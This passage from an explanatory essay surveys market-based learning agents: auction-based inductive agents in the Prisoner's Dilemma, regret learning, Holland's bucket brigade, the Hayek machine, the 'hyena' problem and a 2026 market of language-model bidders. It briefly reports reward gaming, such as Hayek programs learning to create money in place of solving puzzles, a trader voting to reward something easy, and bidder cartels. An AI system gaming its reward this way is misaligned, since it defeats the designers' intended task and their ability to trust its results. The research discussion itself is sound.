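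This is close to what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality in 1983. He argued that equally rational players who know they are equally rational will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best if everyone chooses it. Oesterheld and colleagues consider BRIAs a promising model for studying the idea. But the copies cooperate without reasoning this way. They have no beliefs about each other and learn only what has followed each action.

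A small difference between the agents can end the cooperation. Suppose player 2's list has a useless hypothesis in second place, so that its defecting hypothesis comes third and receives 1/(9n) instead of 1/(4n). In round 7, player 1's defecting hypothesis wins as before, but player 2 cooperates. That hypothesis pays 0.61 and collects 1, so from round 8 it has enough money to bid 1, and it breaks even for as long as player 2 cooperates. Player 2's cooperating hypothesis pays 0.6 a round and gets nothing back. By round 13 it has almost run out of money, and player 2 defects too.

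Real hypotheses could work by breaking the symmetry. Oesterheld's example is a hypothesis that checks one pixel in an image of the wall and recommends defecting only when that pixel has a certain value. If the other agent's choices don't depend on the same pixel, the two agents will not defect together, and defecting will bring a higher reward. In his experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, although their hypotheses were too simple to coordinate across agents. In 2023 he was still unsure whether cooperation could arise unless the auctions were tuned to be exact copies. He raised the possibility of letting hypotheses request tests at matching times in the two auctions. The criterion allows this, but someone would have to build it in.

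There is some evidence that separate learners can become synchronised by accident. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied pairs of simple learning algorithms in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action pays, usually takes the action with the higher estimate, and sometimes experiments at random. The algorithms experiment independently, yet they can fall into cycles in which both cooperate most of the time:

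1. While both cooperate, each forms a high estimate of cooperating.
2. One discovers by experiment that defecting pays more, and switches. The other soon does the same.
3. Both now find that defecting pays little. Since they rarely try cooperating, their estimates of it stay high, and they return to it.

The cycles disappear if the algorithms update every action's estimate at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza mainly wanted to explain how pricing software can keep prices high without intending to collude, a setting in which cooperation comes at the customers' expense. A BRIA likewise learns only from the actions it takes, but its hypotheses can make different promises in different rounds. A hypothesis that detected the cooperative phase of a cycle could recommend defecting in that phase and make an accurate promise. The cycles therefore indicate at best what two BRIAs with very simple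 hypotheses might do.

Kovarik (2024) describes another way to achieve cooperation in a game played only once. Before acting, the players watch a simulation of their own situation, in which simulated players watch a further simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance that the simulation fails. The resulting game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. A player can respond to what happened in the simulations as it would to earlier rounds, so this cooperation again depends on threats, unlike the cooperation between BRIAs.

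### Fictitious play and regret learning

Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their theorem with two older kinds of learning, both of which must converge to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In fictitious play, a player assumes that the other will choose each move as often as in the past, and picks the best reply to that mixture. Defecting is the best reply to any mixture, so the player defects from the start.

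Each round in which a regret learner cooperates adds at least 0.2 to its regret against always defecting. Its average regret can go to zero only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates also goes to zero. Two copies of a regret learner would therefore both learn to defect and earn 0.2, a third of what two copies of a BRIA earn.

In other games, low regret does not guarantee such orthodox behaviour. In one such game, each player picks the letter A or B, in a plain or a "plus" version. A player gets 0.8 if the letters match, and another 0.1 for picking a plus version. The plain versions are strictly dominated, meaning that the plus version of the same letter pays more whatever the other player does. But if the two players alternate between plain A and plain B in step, each earns 0.8 per round, while always playing A-plus would have averaged only 0.5. Neither player therefore has any regret,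 although both play a dominated action every round.

*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) showed that the set of outcomes without regret can include play that uses only strictly dominated actions. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that learning can lead to such play. In some games, suitably chosen no-regret algorithms converge quickly while every player uses a strictly dominated action in every period.

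A stricter standard, called swap regret, rules this out. It compares the player's payoff with what the player would have earned by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. In the example, replacing every plain A with A-plus would have gained 0.1 each time. The comparison still holds the other player's moves fixed, so cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this standard too.

### Whether BRIAs reach an equilibrium

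In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a mixed equilibrium, players randomise. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of moves from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own move, and no player gains by disobeying. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that learners with vanishing swap regret reach correlated equilibria, and that ordinary no-regret learners reach a broader set called coarse correlated equilibria. In both cases, the long-run record of play converges, but the players' choices may keep changing from round to round.

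Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of BRIAs' moves converge to mixed Nash and correlated equilibria. Their folk theorem already shows that this can't hold for all BRIAs, because the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. The open question must therefore be which further conditions lead to equilibrium. Oesterheld mentions on AXRP that the paper's results differ between versions, and that one includes a derivation of Nash equilibrium under some assumptions. A natural candidate for such a condition is that one player's tests are independent of the other's moves. This is enough for equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting then looks better however often the other player cooperates.

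*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* uses a similar condition for agents that choose by a logical inductor's prices. In the limit, an agent's own move must not change the probabilities it gives to the other player's moves. Under that assumption, agents of similar strength that play repeatedly converge to correlated equilibria of the one-round game. The assumption excludes exact copies, for whom each move is conclusive evidence about the other's. A reader asked whether anyone had proved that the assumption holds in a non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players, for whom it seems most doubtful.

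The same work sketches how two such agents might take turns going straight in the game of Chicken, where two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a rich trader in one agent's market makes swerving look bad on even days, and a rich trader in the other's does so on odd days. Each agent learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. This pattern can continue after the traders run out of money, because an agent that experiments with going straight on the wrong day crashes. The pattern is a correlated equilibrium, but not a Nash equilibrium of the single game.

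No later work appears to have settled the question for BRIAs. Two newer proposals for cooperation between learning agents start from different assumptions. In *infra bayesian haggling*, the agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and care about later rounds. Each begins with ambitious hypotheses, under which the other player keeps cooperating while it defects. When these fail, it adopts more modest ones, until the two agents' demands are compatible. Some hypotheses involve a "password", a sequence of moves after which the other player is expected to cooperate, and these could help the agents start cooperating at the same time. The agents need not have the same prior, but if one lowers its demands much faster than the other, they will likely end up in mutual defection. The argument is informal, and its main claims are conjectures.

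*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* comes closer to Hofstadter's idea. Its agents predict their own actions along with the rest of the world, so an agent can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate. The prior favours worlds with simple descriptions, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agents start out expecting some similarity. The paper proves that such agents converge to subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is the best response given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with others'. The proof requires each agent's prior to give some weight to the actual world, including the other agents. To ensure this, the paper uses reflective oracles, which are idealised devices more powerful than any computer, whereas two BRIAs can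 run on ordinary computers.

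## Auctions for plans of several steps

The BRIA auction credits each winning hypothesis only with the reward from its own round, so a hypothesis gets no credit for an action that makes a later reward possible. Suppose rounds come in pairs. In the first round, the agent can take 0.3 or prepare for a reward of 0. In the second, it receives 1 if it prepared and 0 if it did not. Preparing yields 1 per pair, but a BRIA learns to take the 0.3, for the same reason that it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. A hypothesis can accurately promise 0.3 for taking it in every first round and, in every second round, the 1 or 0 that the agent will receive. Each time the agent prepares, it receives 0.3 less than this hypothesis promised.

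If a task comes in separate episodes, the auction can sell a whole plan at once, as Oesterheld suggested. But ten steps with four options each allow about a million fixed plans, and it is hard to tell from a plan's result which of its steps were good. Researchers call this second problem credit assignment. An older line of work, begun in the 1980s, approaches it by having each winner pay its bid to the previous winner.

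### Holland's bucket brigade

The oldest scheme of this kind is the bucket brigade, which the computer scientist John Holland described in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985). It uses simple rules, each with a condition and an action, that trigger one another by posting messages. Each rule has a "strength", which serves as its money. The rules whose conditions hold each bid a fraction of their strength, with higher bids for more specific conditions, and the highest bidders become active. Each active rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. When a reward comes from the environment, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

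Suppose three rules always act one after another, each bids a tenth of its strength, and the last one earns a reward of 10. All three start with zero strength. After the first run, the third rule has a strength of 10. In the second run it pays 1 to the second rule, and in the third run the second rule pays 0.1 to the first, so credit moves back one step per run. With more runs, all three strengths rise towards 100, where each rule would bid the full reward of 10.

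Holland thought a system could learn long plans faster than this. A general rule such as "going home" might stay active for the whole journey. It would receive part of the reward on arrival, and on the next journey it would pay the rule that started the journey, however many steps separated that rule from the reward.

A useless rule can also collect payments by posting a message that helps to trigger a valuable rule. Holland argued that such parasites would die out, because the valuable rule also needs the world to be in the right state. The parasite does nothing to bring that state about, so it often pays its own bid and gets nothing back. He set aside the case in which the parasite is active at the same time as a useful rule. The valuable rule is then triggered, and the parasite takes part of the payment.

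According to *The Credit Assignment Problem*, parasites proved hard to remove, and the field split over them. One group stopped rewarding rules individually and judged whole sets of rules by their overall results, which resembles an auction of whole plans.

### One owner at a time

Eric Baum's answer was the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) blame the failure of Holland's systems on missing property rights. If every active rule shares the reward, a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if it does harm.

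In the Hayek machine, one program at a time owns the world. At each step, every program bids the value it assigns to the state its action would lead to, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. An owner can keep the world by outbidding the others, which is free because it pays itself.

These payments solve the paired-rounds example if each pair is a separate episode. Competing bidders will pay close to 1 for the prepared world, since its owner is about to receive 1. The program that prepares can therefore bid almost 1 in the first round, while the program that takes the 0.3 can't bid more than 0.3 without a loss.

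Baum and Durdanovic argue that a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the system, provided that everything has an owner, sales are voluntary and money is conserved. They assume that bidders make only profitable trades, and expect any that don't to go broke. Baum had already claimed, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), that new programs can enter the market if and only if they have a higher expected value than their direct competitors. Neither claim proves that the system learns the best policy.

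The BRIA proofs carry over only in part. In the BRIA auction, winning bids leave the economy, so hypotheses that overestimate lose their money. In the Hayek machine, winning bids go to the previous owner, so two programs that keep selling the world to each other for 50 lose nothing between them, however small the rewards are. The argument limiting overestimation works again if tasks come in episodes and the first winner of each episode pays its bid out of the economy. All later bids cancel out, so over many episodes the first bids can't exceed the rewards on average, provided the allowances are small enough. Coverage is harder to restore because a hypothesis's income now includes the next winner's bid. A hypothesis that takes a good first step therefore fails its tests for as long as no other hypothesis will pay for the resulting state.

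The Hayek machine learned long plans. Baum and Durdanovic tested it on a puzzle in which the machine must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time, with a reward only at the end. It solved almost all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most eight. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. When Baum and Durdanovic instead chose the winning program at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, the machine never got beyond stacks of six blocks. When they let programs create money, the machine learned to do that instead of solving puzzles.

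These results were hard to repeat. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), rebuilt a later version of Hayek that was supposed to solve stacks of any height. It reached a height of 30 within 1,000 puzzles when they installed the five known successful rules by hand, but typically stopped at 5 when it had to find rules for itself. They wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art".

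### Second-price auctions between steps

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* proved a result about the bids in an auction with a fixed set of bidders, each with one action. The winner of each step pays the second-highest bid and receives the reward plus the next step's highest bid, discounted for the delay.

The gap between those two bids lets a winner raise its bid as far as it likes without paying more, while the previous winner receives the inflated amount. The previous step then looks more valuable than it is, and a bubble forms. Giving every bidder a clone with the same action fixes this. A bidder and its clone value each state equally, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal.

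The central theorem is that if every bidder bids an action's true long-run value, the system follows the best policy and the bids form a Nash equilibrium. This value is the expected total reward if the system takes that action now and chooses optimally afterwards. According to the paper, nobody had proved such a result for the earlier bidding schemes.

The theorem does not show that learning bidders will arrive at these bids, and worse equilibria exist. Suppose one bidder's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100, so neither has a reason to change. Clones make such equilibria less likely by adding competition. In one experiment, the bidders had to move along a line of six positions to reach a reward of 0.8 at the far end. The best version with clones learned the optimal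 policy, which the versions without clones failed to do. The other experiments were also small, such as choosing two operations to turn a distorted image of a digit upright.

This guarantee differs in kind from the BRIA theorems, which cover only single rounds but hold for an infinite list of hypotheses and whatever the environment does.

### If the owner of a plan need not sell

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* and the Hayek machine sell one step at a time. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, which presents ideas Gietelink Oldenziel developed with Sam Eisenstat, asks how to extend the BRIA auction to longer plans. If each step is sold separately, an outsider can wreck a plan by slightly outbidding its owner for one essential step. So it seems better to let a bidder buy a whole sequence of actions for a lump sum, perhaps along with the right to a reward on a later day. The designer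 must then decide whether the owner has to sell when someone offers more for the remaining actions.

If it does not, a rich bidder can buy control for a very long time at a low price and use the income to keep everyone else out. For instance, suppose an incumbent with a wealth of 100 spends all of it on control of the next 1,000 rounds, takes an option that pays 0.5 each round, and ends with 500. A rival knows an option that pays 0.6, so the same block would be worth 600 to it. But if the rival is second on the list and its only income is the example allowances of 1/(n i²), it has saved only about 3.6 after a million rounds. The incumbent can renew its control by bidding anything above that.

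In the single-round auction, allowances solved this problem because no bid needs to exceed 1, so every hypothesis can eventually afford a trial. Bids on a long plan have no such limit, and the incumbent's wealth can grow much faster than its rivals' allowances.

As a remedy, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the current owner rent, a small fraction of its wealth at every step, so that it can't hold out for ever. With a rent of 1 per cent, an owner that earns 0.5 per round never accumulates more than about 50, which is still far more than the rival's 3.6. The rent also penalises plans whose rewards come late. A plan that earns nothing for its first 100 steps would cost its owner 63 per cent of its wealth over that time.

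### If the owner must sell

Forced sales keep the market open, but they also let a latecomer wait for good news before buying. Gietelink Oldenziel calls this latecomer a hyena, because it steals another bidder's prey. In his example, the agent acts on day 1, a fair coin lands on day 2, and the reward arrives on day 3. The reward is 15 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 10, so a sensible bidder should pay up to 10 for the action and its reward.

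The hyena waits to see how the coin lands. After heads, it buys the contract for slightly more than 10, and after tails it makes no offer. The first bidder paid 10, exactly what the contract was worth, but receives about 10 after heads and 5 after tails. That averages 7.5, so the first bidder loses 2.5 on average.

Nor is it enough for the first bidder to lower its bid to 7.5, because the hyena then has less to beat. If the original price is p and the hyena just tops it, the first bidder receives p after heads and 5 after tails. It breaks even when

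p = (p + 5)/2, which gives p = 5.

| Original price | First bidder receives on average | First bidder's profit | Hyena's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 6.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The break-even bid falls from 10 to 5, the worst outcome, because the forced sale takes away the first bidder's gains from good luck but not its losses from bad luck. If another action yields 6 for certain, a bidder that recommends it can now win, and the agent then gets 4 less on average.

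The calculation assumes that the hyena has no competition. If several bidders see the coin land heads and can afford the contract, they push its price towards 15, and the first bidder again receives 10 on average. A large class of hypotheses will contain such rivals, but they need enough wealth to bid 15, and at first only one of them might have that much.

*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers two other repairs. One is for the first bidder to make its terms depend on the coin, for instance by asking for 15 after heads. It would then have to keep track of every event that might change the contract's value, although it needed only the average when it bought. With twenty coins, there would be about a million cases.

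Alternatively, a separate prediction market could estimate the contract's current value, so that bidders would not have to follow the news themselves. Its traders would need an incentive to be accurate about the events that matter for the agent's decisions. But if they profit too directly from those decisions, the agent may again fail to explore, because nobody observes the reward that an untaken action would have brought. Gietelink Oldenziel offers both repairs only as suggestions.

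### Dividing the world into goods

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a market "deep" if each owner sells the whole world to the next. Their version is close to the Hayek machine but, like the BRIA auction, it gradually admits programs from an endless list and gives each an allowance. They also propose a "wide" market, which divides the world into goods such as iron ore. Each program buys only the goods it uses, transforms them and sells the result. It doesn't have to put a value on anything else, and many programs can work at once.

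In principle this makes incumbents less of an obstacle, since a newcomer can start with a small purchase. But the market needs prices at which supply matches demand for all goods at once, and these are often intractable to compute. The proposal assumes a procedure for computing them and leaves open how to divide a world that the programs only partly observe.

The paper's one theorem about neural networks is that for any simple feedforward network, some deep market computes the same output. In the proof, only programs that copy the network's layers receive money. The proof therefore shows that a market can represent the network, but not that trading would ever find it. The paper reports no experiments.

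Later work, from 2026, makes the connection between prices and rewards more exact. It models a fixed network of producers and final consumers, in which the price of a good equals its direct benefit plus the value of whatever producers further along make from it. Reinforcement learning computes the long-run value of a state by the same kind of recursion. In a simple chain of producers, the prices also match the quantities computed by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each part of a neural network should change. *The Credit Assignment Problem* likewise describes backpropagation as essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do.

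On this account, prices are the rewards that an economy as a whole gives to its parts. The equations hold for a fixed network with given consumer preferences. They do not explain where those preferences come from, and the way the market adjusts over time is an assumption. They also do not cover bidders with limited wealth, the case in which incumbents and hyenas cause harm.

A looser sketch combines a prediction market, an auction for control of the next several steps, and a vote on what the agent should value. The same traders take part in all three, so those that predict or act well gain more influence over the agent's values. The prediction market resembles the second repair for the hyena problem, and auctioning control over several steps raises the question of forced sales again. Critics pointed out that a rich trader could vote to reward something easy and then keep collecting the reward.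 The reply was that other traders would notice and bid up the price of acting, and that extra votes could become steadily more expensive. No theorem or experiment yet supports either side.

### A market of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent test, uses language models as bidders. It gives copies of one model different instructions, including a condition for when each should bid. Each winner pays the previous winner, except that the first winner's payment leaves the economy. The last winner to act collects the reward for the outcome. Bidders also pay rent, and the system removes those that go bankrupt. It adds altered copies of rich bidders and corrected versions of failed ones.

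A newcomer bids slightly more than every competitor at the first step where it can act, and its bid stays fixed from then on. It therefore wins its first auction without having to save up, and a rich incumbent can't block it. But an untested newcomer can interrupt a plan that works. Kwee and colleagues had suspected that a similar rule slowed their system down, because new programs always won and disrupted a complete solution. Qi and colleagues also tried letting bids change, but fixed bids worked better.

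If good newcomers keep arriving and the payoffs from a recurring step follow a stable pattern, the highest surviving bid at that step provably ends up close to the value of the best available bidder there. If it were much lower, a better newcomer could bid slightly more and still make a profit. The same process would eventually take away most of a hyena's profit, since other bidders that wait for heads would keep raising the price. But in a plan of several steps, the payoffs from a step include the next winner's bid, which changes as bidders come and go, so they may not follow a stable pattern.

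The analysis also allows for cartels of colluding bidders. Payments between members cancel out, so bankruptcy removes a cartel only if it loses money to outsiders overall. A cartel that avoids such losses can survive and may even become a monopoly.

On a set of mathematics problems, bidders built from the small model Llama-3.1-8B and limited to short answers improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in their best run. The average over runs was 43.9 per cent, so a typical market did worse than the same model working alone without those limits, which scored 51.9 per cent.

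On questions about company finances, Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copies of rich bidders | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed bidders | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One model with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

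The auction added 4.5 points on average, much less than replacing bidders did. In another run, Qi and colleagues added a bidder with access to every tool. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while bidders with one tool each continued to spread.

John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that these markets had only 10 to 17 bidders and that the researchers still planned to compare them with stronger single models given the same amount of computing.
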